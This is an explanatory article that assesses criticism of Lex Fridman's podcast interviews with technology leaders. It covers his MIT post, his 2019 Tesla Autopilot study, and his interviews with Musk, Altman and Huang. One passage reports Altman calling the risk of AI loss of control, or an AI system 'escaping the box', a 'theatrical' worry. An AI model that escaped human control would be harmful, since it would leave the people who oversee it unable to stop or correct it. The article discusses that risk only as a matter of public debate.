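# Criticism of Lex Fridman's interviews with AI leaders

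## Fridman's career, his podcast and the dispute over his MIT credentials

Lex Fridman is an American computer scientist and the host of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview series about artificial intelligence, science, business and politics. He began it in 2018 as the *Artificial Intelligence Podcast* and gave it his own name in 2020. Most episodes have a single guest, who talks for two hours or more. Guests have included Elon Musk of Tesla, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and several presidents and prime ministers. *The Idiot* (2025), Maddy Crowell's profile of Fridman for the Columbia Journalism Review, put his YouTube audience at close to five million subscribers. His channel has some 855 million views and about 4.88 million subscribers, up from the 3.6 million that the Boston Globe reported in February 2024. The show is still running.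 In September 2026, *Ladybird browser gets a surprise shoutout on Lex Fridman’s podcast with DHH* (Cubbins, 2026) covered an episode with the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson.

The early show stayed close to Fridman's own field. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Max Tegmark*, Fridman recalls that his first guest was Tegmark, an MIT physicist known for his warnings about the long-term dangers of AI. The episode list in *Lexicap*, an archive of machine-generated captions, shows that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman all appeared before Musk. So Fridman could attract prominent guests from the AI world before he was famous.

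### The charges against his style

Critics usually call Fridman's interviews softball, meaning that the questions are easy to answer and unlikely to embarrass the guest. Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge, a technology news site, called him a "softball interviewer" in 2023. The critics want his interviews with heads of AI companies to be closer to accountability interviews, which are meant to make powerful people explain their conduct and answer the evidence against them. An easy opening question does little harm if a hard one follows, because much of the difference between the two kinds of interview is whether follow-up questions test the guest's answer or ask about what it left out.

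The complaints about Fridman amount to three charges:

- **He asks few follow-up questions.** Crowell writes in CJR that he lets guests speak largely uninterrupted for hours, and that he hardly ever challenges a false statement.
- **He is deferential.** Deference here means treating a guest's standing or achievements as a reason not to challenge them. Siobhan McHugh, a podcast scholar at the University of Wollongong, told Crowell that the show is "glorified PR". In her account guests present the sides of themselves they like, which gets Fridman access to more famous guests, and the famous guests bring listeners.
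- **His neutrality lets falsehoods stand.** Nathan J. Robinson, who edits the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, argues that a host has a duty to know the subject and to challenge guests who say false things, because many listeners will not recognize propaganda when they hear it.

These are worth keeping apart because evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. An interviewer can ask many follow-up questions about how a machine works and still defer to the guest on whether anyone should build it. A host who doesn't revere a guest may still let a falsehood pass because he doesn't know the facts.

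Fridman replies that critics are judging him by the rules of a job he doesn't hold. "I'm not a journalist nor a documentary filmmaker," he has told listeners. That is a fair answer to anyone who accuses him of breaking a professional code, but a weaker one to McHugh and Robinson, who object to what listeners come away believing. Bhaskar Sunkara, the founding editor of the socialist magazine *Jacobin* and a former guest, addresses their complaint more directly. He told Crowell that people who talk at length on their own terms reveal a lot about how they see the world, and that listeners are sophisticated enough not to be won over by whoever spoke last. How far that holds for AI executives depends on what they said when given time to talk, and on what Fridman asked next.

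### What he is at MIT

Critics also question Fridman's authority as an interviewer. The best-known example is Julia Black's April 2023 profile for Business Insider, whose headline called the podcast a "safe space for the anti-woke tech elite". Black depicted him as playing up his connection to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to win access to guests, and wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether he has the credentials for the role he has taken on. Critics who repeat the point tend to treat three separate claims as one: that he has no real post at MIT, that he lets people think his post is more substantial than it is, and that his research record is thin.

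Fridman does have a post at MIT, contrary to the claim that he has none. He earned all his degrees at Drexel University in Philadelphia, where his father was a professor. He received a bachelor's and a master's in computer science in 2010 and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering in 2014. For his doctoral thesis, he studied whether a computer or phone can recognize its user from behavior, such as the way the person types. According to CJR, he joined MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics in 2015 as a postdoctoral associate, a temporary research job for recent PhDs, and later became a research scientist there. At MIT, a research scientist is a member of the research staff, not a professor or a student. MIT's press office told Crowell that Fridman has been affiliated with the institute since 2015 and is now a research scientist at the Laboratory for Information and Decision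 Systems (LIDS).

Black reported that in 2019 Fridman left AgeLab, the group at the transportation center where he had studied drivers, and took an unpaid role in the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. By January 2022 LIDS listed him among its research staff. In February 2024 the Boston Globe reported that MIT was paying him, and that he lived in Texas but was on campus "regularly". His unpaid period therefore ended by early 2024, and perhaps two years sooner. Until December 2025 he also did research for a center that MIT runs jointly with Saudi Arabia's national science agency.

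It is harder to settle whether he lets "MIT" suggest more than this, because that depends on what listeners infer. The labels are close to accurate. On his website, Fridman describes himself as a research scientist at MIT. In Apple's podcast directory, the listing for *Lex Fridman Podcast* used the looser "an AI researcher at MIT and beyond". Neither calls him a professor. He comes closest to overstatement in *Lex Fridman*, his page on an MIT site, which lists "Research Scientist, MIT, 2015 - current (2025)" and leaves out both his start as a postdoc and his unpaid period, though plenty of academics compress their résumés in the same way.

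The stronger version of the complaint is that Fridman's MIT affiliation makes him seem more prominent in the field than he is. His friend Andrew Huberman, a Stanford neuroscientist who also hosts a large podcast, introduced him in the Huberman Lab episode *Dr. Lex Fridman* first as an MIT research scientist, then as an expert on AI and robotics, and only then as a podcaster. A listener who knows nothing about university job titles may well picture a leading figure in the field. Fridman didn't write that introduction, but his own descriptions of himself also mention MIT near the beginning.

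Fridman lists 25 papers on his MIT page. Most are about using cameras to study drivers, identifying people from their behavior, and wireless networks. One won a Best Paper award in 2017 at CHI, the main conference on how people interact with computers, and another got an honorable mention there the next year. This is a respectable record for a research scientist in that area. However, none of the 25 is about large language models, the subject of his best-known interviews and the technology that made OpenAI and its rivals famous.

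In Black's profile, Sertac Karaman, the director of LIDS, commended Fridman's ideas and research accomplishments. Karaman knows the work firsthand, but he also runs the laboratory that employs Fridman, so the conference awards are more independent evidence. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics at MIT, told the Boston Globe that Fridman is "helping people understand science" and works at a "higher intellectual level" than many journalists who cover it. Wilczek was praising how Fridman explains science, which is compatible with almost any view of Fridman's research. An AI researcher who would not be named suggested to Black that Fridman may have given up academic rigor for fame, but anonymous remarks like this are hard to weigh. The critics' one specific piece of evidence is the paper that brought Fridman to Musk's attention.

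### The Tesla Autopilot study

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed while the human is supposed to watch the road and take over when needed. Decades of research on automation suggest that people are bad at this kind of supervision because their attention drifts more as the machine performs better. In spring 2019 Fridman and five colleagues released *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, which reported that the drivers they had recorded did not show this drift in attention. The paper was a preprint, meaning it was made public before other experts had reviewed it for a journal or conference.

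The data came from a larger MIT project that put cameras in people's cars. A commenter on the technology forum Slashdot who claimed to be one of the drivers described three cameras, aimed at the face, the hands and the road, and equipment that logged data from the car itself. The data covered 323,384 miles, according to Rei's summary in *MIT Study*, on the same forum. Autopilot was in control for 34.8 percent of that distance, or roughly 112,500 miles.

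Fridman's team then annotated 18,928 "disengagements", the moments when Autopilot was switched off, and found that 8,729 involved a "tricky situation", meaning one challenging enough to call for the driver. Several people watched the recording of each tricky situation and discussed it until they agreed on whether the driver had anticipated the trouble or responded in time. They concluded that the driver had done so in every case. By Rei's breakdown, which uses a slightly lower total, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 percent of the tricky situations and reacted promptly in 4.5 percent, while the remaining 4.9 percent were listed as "other".

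The authors called this ability "functional vigilance", which covers both noticing a critical signal and judging when to let the system drive. They offered two explanations for the result. Drivers learn the system's limits by using it, and the system got into difficulty often enough to keep them from trusting it too much. Rei pointed out that, if the second explanation is right, drivers may get worse as Autopilot improves.

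When something happens zero times in *n* independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true rate, with 95 percent confidence, at about 3/*n*. The 2019 paper found no failures in 8,729 situations, which would put the limit at one failure in roughly 2,900 if the situations were independent. They weren't, because a small group of people produced all of them. *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*, an earlier news report on the same project that the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reposted, counted 34 owners and 22 cars. If the 2019 paper rested on about that many people, and the question is what share of Tesla drivers are dangerously inattentive, then *n* is about 34 and the limit is close to 9 percent.

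Even that assumes a random sample of drivers, and this sample was far from random. Edward Niedermeyer, a journalist who covers the car industry, examined the study's design in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. The researchers had found Tesla owners through flyers, word of mouth and online forums, including one with a strongly pro-Tesla culture. Niedermeyer argued that some of those owners probably held Tesla stock, and that people who like the company might drive with special care in a study that could vindicate it. Other participants in the wider MIT project had their criminal and driving records checked and received more training than an ordinary buyer gets before borrowing cars from the university. The Slashdot commenter recalled thinking about the cameras perhaps 1 percent of the time, which is weak evidence against the idea that participants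 drove more carefully because they were being studied.

Counting disengagements seems at least as serious a limitation. If Autopilot drifted while a driver was looking at a phone, and the driver got away with it without touching the controls, there would be no disengagement to record. The method can detect a late takeover but is poorly suited to detecting a failure to take over. The study also provides little evidence about crashes. Its data contained none, and with roughly one death per 100 million miles on American roads, 112,500 miles would provide almost no evidence about the risk of death.

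Fridman and his co-authors admitted much of this. They noted that their drivers were technically minded, that no teenagers took part, that attention might slip over longer periods, and that functional vigilance might not translate into safety. Niedermeyer credited them for this and blamed the most sweeping reading on Musk, who had quoted the paper on Twitter without the caveats. Niedermeyer also disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter after an earlier criticism. Later accounts have kept some of the exaggeration. CJR describes the study as claiming that people don't become distracted in semi-automated cars, but the abstract refers only to "drivers in this dataset".

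Missy Cummings, an engineering professor then at Duke University who studies how people work with automation, called the study "deeply flawed", objecting to its methods and small sample. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, picked her as an adviser in 2021, Musk called her record "extremely biased against Tesla", according to Fortune (2023). She replied in a later interview that she is "not anti-Tesla" and objects to irresponsible uses of new technology. She also sat on the board of Veoneer, a company that promoted a laser sensor Musk has scorned, as The Star (2021) reported. That is a relevant interest, but it doesn't change the fact that the study had a small sample and self-selected drivers.

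Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, suggested that Fridman should have put the paper through peer review before seeking press coverage, and he blocked her on Twitter. This episode probably harmed his standing among researchers more than the paper's statistics did. Preprints are normal in computer science, and a paper on the wider data collection did appear in a journal in 2019. Seeking coverage before review was a problem here because the Autopilot result contradicted established research on a matter of public safety, and the head of Tesla was already using it.

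The paper later disappeared from MIT's website, as Black reported, and it isn't among the 25 that Fridman lists. A preprint can disappear from a research group's page because someone lost faith in it, or merely because its lead author moved on, as Fridman did that year. Treating the removal as a retraction, as people sometimes do, therefore goes too far. A journal that retracts a paper normally gives a reason.

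MIT researchers returned to the same recordings in 2021, when Fridman was no longer leading the project. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* modeled where drivers looked around 290 disengagements in ordinary highway driving. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, described the finding as a noticeable drop in attention with Autopilot on. This doesn't quite refute the 2019 paper. The later team measured glances around uneventful handovers, while Fridman's team had judged whether drivers acted in time when something was going wrong, and a driver could look away more often and still take over promptly. The researchers also cautioned that the effect of such inattention on safety was unknown. Still, the newer result fits the older literature and makes the reassuring reading of Fridman's paper harder to defend.

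### The first Musk interview

Shortly after the paper came out, Tesla proposed a podcast conversation with Musk. Fridman explained the terms at the start of *Elon Musk*, the eighteenth episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said he had accepted with full control over the questions and what he released, and had cut "nothing of substance". He also said that he had never spoken with Musk before, that Tesla had never funded his research, and that he had never owned its cars or stock.

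These are more disclosures than many interviewers make, and no evidence has come out that contradicts them. It is still awkward that a company offered its chief executive to a researcher who had just published a result it liked. CJR reports that the interview took Fridman's viewership from the thousands into the millions and gave him access to Silicon Valley. The two men later became friends. All of this could have happened without a bargain, and the project had been recording drivers for about three years by then, so it began too early for anyone to have designed it to win an interview. But Fridman must have noticed that work a powerful man finds agreeable can lead to access.

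The conversation is short and technical, and Fridman challenged Musk more than its reputation suggests. When Musk said Tesla treats every driver input as an error, Fridman objected that the driver may want to leave the highway, and asked how Tesla tells the difference. He described his own study, then raised the criticism that a small minority of irresponsible drivers might behave quite differently from his volunteers. He also brought up using cameras to monitor drivers, which he favored and Musk thought would soon be pointless, and he told listeners in the introduction that they disagreed about it.

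He was much gentler with Musk's forecasts. Musk predicted that by the end of 2020 at the latest, a human who intervened would make the car less safe, and said he would be "shocked" if he was wrong. He compared such a driver to an elevator operator with a lever. Fridman called this "a really powerful statement" and moved on to driver monitoring without asking what data supported the date. At the end of 2020, Tesla was still telling its drivers to keep watching the road.

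## Whether he asks AI leaders follow-up questions

Fridman's second interview with Sam Altman, an almost two-hour conversation from March 2024, is a good test of the charge that he rarely follows up. Altman had recently been through what he called the most painful professional experience of his life. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed him as chief executive. Its stated reason was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). Going by the dates in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI then had two interim chiefs in five days before Altman came back with a mostly new board.

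### The board crisis

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Fridman opens with Altman's dismissal and stays on or near it from 1:05 to 24:39. When Altman says that he no longer spends much time thinking about it, Fridman tells him that it is still useful to revisit how the board worked and the tension between money and research. At 17:58 Altman objects that they have spent 20 minutes on one dramatic weekend, when OpenAI is "really about the other seven years". Fridman replies that human civilization isn't about Nazi Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union either, but people still focus on it because extreme moments give insight into human nature.

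Some of his questions about governance are pointed. He asks whether the old board had too much power and what the new one fixes. He also mentions that many people criticized the choice of Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as a director, and asks how the selection worked. Altman says that the old directors suggested Summers, that the two sides settled on him in the heat of the moment, and that they had no time to design a rigorous process.

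Fridman never tells Altman what the board accused him of, or asks whether it was true. He comes closest at 6:01, when he asks how "deep and rigorous" the board's deliberation was, then suggests his own answer, that a few conversations might simply have escalated. Altman says the directors were well-meaning on the whole, and that people under time pressure make "suboptimal decisions". The directors had described their process as a deliberative review, which conflicts with Altman's account. Fridman could have asked what the time pressure was or what the review had looked at, but he asks about the board's power instead.

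Fridman had another chance to follow up around 13:30, when Altman recalled that on the day of his dismissal he "really couldn't get much in the way of answers". The natural next question was what Altman now thought the directors had meant. Fridman instead remarked that Altman had accepted the death of his company, and then asked whether he had been able to sleep. Most of his questions between 12:39 and 18:00 similarly concerned Altman's low points, how he coped, and what he admired in Mira Murati, the first interim CEO. At 22:47 Fridman asked whether the affair had made Altman more hesitant to trust people. A listener who had missed the news would learn only that Altman had found it harder to trust others, not that the directors had said, in effect, that they couldn't rely on what he told them.

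Altman might have refused to discuss the accusation, but that isn't much of a reason to leave the question out, since listeners would at least have learned that the accusation existed. Fridman was willing to risk a refusal elsewhere in the interview. When he asked about Q*, a rumored OpenAI research project, Altman said he wasn't ready to talk about it. Fridman pointed out that this answer "means there's something to talk about", and Altman then said a little about wanting better reasoning in OpenAI's systems.

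There is a similar gap when Fridman asks Altman about Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director when the board dismissed Altman. Fridman jokes about whether OpenAI is holding Sutskever in a secret nuclear facility, then asks how the two men get on, why Sutskever has been so quiet, and what he "saw". The last question refers to an internet joke that Sutskever had glimpsed artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Altman says nobody at OpenAI has seen AGI, praises Sutskever for taking safety seriously, and tells Fridman to ask Sutskever the rest. Fridman doesn't ask what part Sutskever played in the dismissal, or what he has said to Altman about it since.

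The following week, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who writes a newsletter on AI, published notes on the interview that include several follow-up questions Fridman didn't ask. In his first answer, Altman says he sometimes thought the crisis would be "one of the worst things to ever happen for AI safety". Mowshowitz wanted to know why, if Altman thought that, he hadn't backed Murati and a search for an outside successor. He concluded that Altman had been willing to put safety at risk to keep power. That conclusion is too quick, because Altman may have believed that his return was the safest outcome, but the question was still worth asking. Fridman next asked whether Altman had expected some kind of power struggle, which Altman could answer without explaining any of his decisions.

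### Safety, power and loss of control

At 1:26:50 Fridman asks what OpenAI's process for safety is "in general". Altman's answer is equally general. He says safety will at some point be mostly what the whole company thinks about, and "it's not like you have one safety team". Fridman asks what harms this covers, and Altman lists foreign governments stealing the model, technical work on keeping AI systems in line with human wishes, and effects on society and the economy. Fridman asks how hard the foreign governments are trying. "They're trying", says Altman. Fridman asks what kind of accent they have, Altman declines to go further, and by 1:28:37 they are talking about GPT-5. Mowshowitz noted that Altman offered no specifics, but "Lex wasn't asking for them".

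Two months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which was trying to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. It would be unfair to blame Fridman for not knowing this in March. But OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power in July 2023, so he could have asked Altman whether the team was getting it. Altman would have found that question much harder to answer with a general statement about the whole company.

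Fridman had missed a similar chance at 1:15:21, when he asked whether Altman felt the pressure of an arms race between AI companies. Altman said "definitely in some ways" and added that OpenAI spends a lot of time talking about the need to prioritize safety. Fridman didn't ask for a case in which the pressure had changed a decision. Altman still talks about the subject in general terms. In September 2026 he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). An example from 2024 of OpenAI slowing down, or failing to, would have let listeners compare that principle with what the company had done.

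Fridman's best question in the interview comes at 1:37:59. He observes that whoever builds AGI first gets a lot of power, and asks, "Do you trust yourself with that much power?" Altman talks for almost three minutes. He says neither he nor anyone else should have total control over OpenAI or AGI, and that governments need to set rules. He also says the board could legally fire him but "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he calls a governance failure. He defends what he did, but concedes it is now harder to look Fridman in the eye and say the board can just fire him.

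This admission went against Altman's interest, and he made it in reply to an open question, without interruption. It is probably the strongest evidence in the interview for Sunkara's view that people reveal a lot when they can talk at length. An opening accusation might well have drawn a prepared defense.

Fridman barely followed up on Altman's answer. He thanked him, called the answer powerful and insightful, and said that people can "manipulate the masses into overriding the board". This was a serious point to raise with Altman, who had just described overriding a board. But in the next sentence Fridman offered "a much more positive version", in which the people keep some power and the board can't have too much. Altman agreed that a balance of power is a good thing, and he never had to say what would allow a future board to remove him.

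An hour and a half earlier, at 7:03, Altman had complained that the directors of a nonprofit have quite a lot of power and "don't really answer to anyone but themselves". Now he was saying that OpenAI's directors had been unable to enforce their most important decision. Both can be true, since a board can have great power on paper and little in practice, but they suggest opposite changes. If the old board was too powerful, OpenAI needed directors who answered to someone else, and if it was too weak, OpenAI needed directors who could withstand pressure from the chief executive and his supporters. Fridman didn't ask which problem Altman was trying to fix.

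At 1:41:34 Fridman turns to loss of control, the risk that an advanced AI system acts against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. Altman says this isn't his top worry at the moment. Fridman follows up briefly three times. He first asks why not, suggesting that there are many other things to worry about. He then asks whether Altman could be surprised, and Altman says of course, adding that the problem is "super hard" and that OpenAI has great people working on it. Finally, Fridman suggests that Altman doesn't think a system could very easily "escape the box at this time" and connect to the internet.

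Altman replies that this is a "theatrical risk". He had introduced the idea half an hour earlier with a comparison to energy. Air pollution has killed more people than nuclear reactors have, he said, but people would rather live near a coal plant because we give more weight to dangers that would make a good climax for a film. He now says that a big group of smart, well-meaning safety researchers got "super-hung up" on loss of control without, he would argue, making much progress. He is glad they work on it, but thinks it has crowded other serious risks out of the discussion.

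Fridman and Altman discuss loss of control for less than a minute and a half. Fridman then asks whether the shift key on Altman's keyboard is broken, since Altman doesn't capitalize his tweets, and they talk about capital letters for more than three and a half minutes.

Because Fridman changed the subject there, Altman never had to say what his top worry was or defend his comparison. Calling a risk theatrical is a claim about why people pay attention to it, and is little evidence of how likely it is. Mowshowitz, who was mostly happy with the interview, called this passage "strategically hostile". He partly agrees with Altman, because he thinks the field neglects less dramatic dangers. But the dangers he has in mind are themselves ways of losing control, caused by competition without anyone intending harm. A good follow-up would have been to ask whether Altman's slow-burning risks include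 losing control in this way.

Fridman suggests an answer in several of his follow-ups in these exchanges. He suggests that the board may have acted after a few conversations, that there is a lot of other stuff to worry about, and that it isn't easy for the system to escape yet. A guest can accept the suggestion, or leave it unchallenged and talk about something related. Fridman may do this more out of conversational habit than deference, but it makes the questions easier, and a simple count of follow-ups wouldn't show this.

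### Follow-up questions about the technology

He does better when the subject is how OpenAI builds and releases its models. Altman suggested at 1:24:06 that a company should publish a description of how its model ought to behave, so that outsiders can tell a bug from a policy they dislike. Fridman objected that such documents can be very high-level, like Google's principles. Altman agreed that this wouldn't work, and said that the document would have to specify what the model should do with a particular request. Fridman asked what it should say if someone asks whether Trump or Biden is better. Altman accepted that the company should have to state both the principle and the answer it wants, which is more specific than his first suggestion and gives people a standard to hold OpenAI to.

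Fridman also got a useful answer by disagreeing. When Altman said that progress felt continuous to him, Fridman told him that from outside it looked like a series of leaps. OpenAI releases its models in stages to avoid shocking the world, and Altman took the objection seriously. He said that if people like Fridman still saw leaps, OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark" and maybe should release GPT-5 in a different way.

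Even on technology, though, Fridman tends not to press when an answer would hurt the guest. At 40:05 he asked Altman whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Altman answered a moral question instead, saying that creators deserve payment. Fridman compared the situation to the music industry's move from CDs to Spotify and did not return to the legal question. When Altman said that OpenAI uses "lots of human data", Fridman challenged the word "lots", then joked that for an introvert three people is a lot. Altman confirmed that more than three people label the data.

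Fridman's clearest omission is a follow-up question about Altman's financial interest in Helion. At 1:11:51 Fridman asks who will solve nuclear fusion, which Altman considers the answer to AI's demand for energy. Altman says he thinks Helion is doing the best work. He had invested in Helion and raised money for it, as *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* had reported, but neither man mentions this. Altman should arguably have volunteered it, but the interest was public, and Fridman could have raised it in one sentence without hostility.

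Mowshowitz's overall judgment was favorable. He wrote that Fridman "overperformed", asking harder questions and going deeper than Mowshowitz had expected, and that he got what seemed to be many genuine answers. Mowshowitz thought this might be close to the best result possible, given Fridman's skills and a host's need to keep getting interviews. But he also wrote that two hours with Dwarkesh Patel, another podcaster who interviews the heads of AI companies, would have been "far more juicy".

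The praise should carry some weight, because Mowshowitz knows the subject and was plainly willing to criticize Altman. But it partly reflects low expectations. Mowshowitz was also unusually well equipped to notice that Altman's account of the weekend wasn't quite consistent and to write the objection into his notes, while most of the audience depended on Fridman to point it out.

### Jensen Huang in 2026

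A few transcripts are not a representative sample of the more than 500 numbered episodes Fridman had released by November 2026, and his interviews with famous executives may differ from the rest. But a later interview can at least show whether the pattern was limited to Altman. In March 2026, Fridman interviewed Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which designs the chips that run much of the AI industry.

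Fridman introduces Nvidia as one of the most important companies "in the history of human civilization" and often praises its engineering. He also listens closely and follows up on his guest's answers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang mentions that Nvidia couldn't afford to put CUDA, its software for general computing on graphics chips, on its gaming products. Fridman asks why he did it anyway. Huang then says that CUDA raised the cost of those products by half when the company's gross margin was 35 percent, and that Nvidia's market value fell from perhaps $6–8 billion to about $1.5 billion. Later, Huang calls the waste of spare electricity a "three-way problem" but explains only two parts of it, and Fridman asks for the third.

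Fridman's most persistent questioning is about Nvidia's suppliers. At 39:17 he asks Huang how much they keep him up at night, naming the Dutch firm ASML, which makes machines for printing chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. "All the time", says Huang, who then describes at length how he persuades other chief executives to invest. Fridman returns to the subject at 46:35, asking, "But do you worry about certain bottlenecks?" He again names the machines and the packaging of chips, and asks whether the suppliers can expand as fast as Nvidia needs. This is a strong follow-up because it is specific and presses Huang on capacity, which his long answer about relationships hadn't dealt with.

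Huang now says he doesn't worry. He told the suppliers what he needed, they told him what they would do, and he believes them. "That's great to hear", says Fridman, and moves on to electricity. Huang's answer has changed from "all the time" to "no" in less than eight minutes. He may have meant that constant work on the problem lets him sleep, which is roughly what he said between the two answers. But Nvidia's growth depends on the suppliers' promises, so Huang has an obvious reason to sound confident about them. Fridman misses the chance to ask what would happen if a supplier fell short.

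Patel interviewed Huang on the Dwarkesh Podcast the next month, and according to the episode's chapter list, they spent more than 37 minutes on whether American companies should sell AI chips to China. When Fridman brought up China, he asked how the country had built so many successful technology companies. Huang talked for about four minutes about its engineers, schools and competition between cities, and export restrictions didn't come up in that exchange.

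Alex Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology writes in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic* (2026) that Huang "stumbled" and lost his calm when Patel pressed him, and that his answers about competition and selling into China fell flat. Even under pressure, Huang was an "unreliable narrator" with an agenda to promote, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. But Patel's listeners could hear which positions Huang had trouble defending.

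## Friendship, access and the case for friendly interviews

The omissions in the Altman and Huang interviews could come from politeness or habit, but critics who accuse Fridman of deference usually suspect that he wants to protect his access. Access is an interviewer's ability to get important people to agree to talk, and to come back. The critics argue that leaders prefer hosts who don't challenge them, so a host who depends on famous guests has a reason to stay agreeable. Leaders can then reach millions of people without facing serious questions, and have less need to talk to reporters. McHugh's "glorified PR" sums up the complaint. In CJR, Crowell asks what incentive leaders have to accept serious questioning when softball podcasts offer them a larger audience.

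### Why executives go on the show

Technology executives seem to like friendly hosts. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg wrote in March 2024 that the industry had been looking for ways to "go direct", or get its message out without traditional media, which some in the industry consider adversarial and unfair. In the extracts that Talking Biz News published, she describes the ideal interviewer for this as someone who offers a platform and isn't a journalist, and gives Fridman as an example. Edelman's *Tech Podcasters*, from a large public relations firm, quotes an unnamed journalist who calls such shows "a safe space for prominent people". The journalist also complained of competing with podcasters for an audience, and so had a stake in the matter.

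Fridman offers his guests more than gentle treatment. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, came on in December 2023. Lopatto argued in *Jeff Bezos wants Elon Musk to know Blue Origin is serious now* that he was there to announce that Blue Origin, his rocket company, would move faster and take on Musk's SpaceX. She thought Fridman suited Bezos because he is a softball interviewer, the technology elite listens to his show, and viewers associate him with Musk. *Critiquing the Commentators*, from the conservative site PJ Media, likewise mentions both Fridman's audience of millions and his non-combative style, and guesses that guests care more about the style. That guess is hard to check because Fridman has offered both for years.

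Musk has shown the preference for friendly hosts but hasn't always acted on it. In March 2024 he gave a combative interview to Don Lemon, a former CNN host. Fortune's *Elon Musk's interview with Don Lemon shot out sparks* (2024) lists ketamine and immigration among the subjects that caused friction. Musk later said he would never let Lemon interview him again, according to nss magazine. The year before, he had also talked to David Faber of CNBC (2023) and to Andrew Ross Sorkin of the New York Times (Rev, *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview*, 2023). He spoke to Sorkin in the same month as his fourth appearance on Fridman's show.

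So Musk wasn't using Fridman as a substitute for reporters, at least in 2023. Huang also went from Fridman to the more demanding Patel within a month. Crowell's worry about incentives is reasonable, but she doesn't name an AI executive who stopped giving interviews to reporters because podcasts were available. A leader could use friendly shows more selectively, still seeing most reporters but dropping the few who press hardest. Musk's reaction to Lemon looks like an example.

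### What Fridman has to lose

Fridman's own incentives are harder to establish. Famous guests attract listeners and therefore sponsors, such as the online shopping company Shopify, which he promotes at the start of episodes. He had learned from his first Musk interview how much one guest could do for the show. But he also has a job at MIT, regularly interviews historians and engineers whom few listeners will have heard of, and now has an audience that executives want to reach.

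They can't easily build that audience themselves. Huet recalls that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz started a site called Future.com in 2021 to offer an "optimistic lens on technology", and that it dried up after about a year. An independent host with a large following can probably annoy guests more than the access argument assumes and still get interviews.

Patel's career supports this. In 2024 Huet grouped him with Fridman as a podcaster who lets technology leaders explain themselves in long, meandering conversations. Two years later, Patel pressed Huang hard on selling chips to China. Mowshowitz is right that a host has to keep getting interviews, but he already considered Patel the more revealing interviewer in 2024, and Huang still went on Patel's show.

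The access argument holds even if Fridman isn't calculating. If he is gentle with everyone, executives who want gentle treatment will choose him, and listeners will hear much the same interviews as if he had traded easy questions for access. This explanation fits the evidence better, because Crowell describes him as never confrontational, and many of his guests are academics who can do little for his career. It also means that his sincerity, which admirers often cite, doesn't rebut the complaint.

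### His friendship with Musk

Fridman has a personal reason to be kind to Musk as well as a professional one. Fast Company Middle East's *Tech bro podcasts are obsessed with alpha men* reports that the two men spent three hours practicing mixed martial arts in July 2023. Fridman posted photos and told his followers that he was "extremely impressed" with Musk's strength and skill. The next month he named Musk among the friends he had celebrated his birthday with. Musk came on the show for the fourth time in November, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*.

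At the end of that interview, Fridman asked Musk about his inner life. "My mind is a storm," Musk said, adding that people may think they want to be him but don't understand what it is like. After a long pause, Fridman asked, "How are you doing?" Musk mumbled that he was okay overall. Crowell found him briefly vulnerable and human here, and Fridman's manner deserves some of the credit. But Musk evidently didn't need a friend to interview him to talk about his feelings, since he also discussed his emotional state with Sorkin that month and said he had "no problem being hated", according to Rev.

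A friend is badly placed to ask about misconduct, because even an honest interviewer will find some questions too awkward to ask someone he trains with. Listeners can't tell which questions he left out, but Fridman has been open about the friendship, so they can at least take it into account.

The friendship came up again when Fridman interviewed Altman in March 2024. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later left, was suing the company, and his chatbot, Grok, competed with ChatGPT. Fridman and Altman discussed the dispute for almost ten minutes, from 24:39 to 34:32 in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. Fridman called Musk "our mutual friend" and asked to what degree Musk had a point.

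This was a fair opening, and Altman conceded in reply that OpenAI's structure did look "eyebrow-raising, to say the least". He said that OpenAI had begun as a research lab with no idea that it would sell products, then needed far more money and repeatedly patched its structure. When Fridman said that people at OpenAI had chosen to part ways with Musk, Altman corrected him, saying that Musk had chosen to leave. Fridman asked him to describe exactly what had happened. Altman said that Musk had expected OpenAI to fail, had wanted total control, and at various times had wanted to turn it into a for-profit company or merge it with Tesla. Fridman's follow-up question therefore drew out a specific account that Musk could confirm or dispute.

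Fridman was willing to criticize Musk in this exchange. He said Musk had partly mischaracterized how uncertain OpenAI's founders were in the early days. At 30:23 he said he didn't think Musk's lawsuit was "legally serious" and saw it more as a way to make a point about AGI. But he gave no legal reason for this view and never explained Musk's claims, so listeners couldn't judge it. The remark also made things easier for Altman, who went on to question Musk's motives and didn't have to answer the suit.

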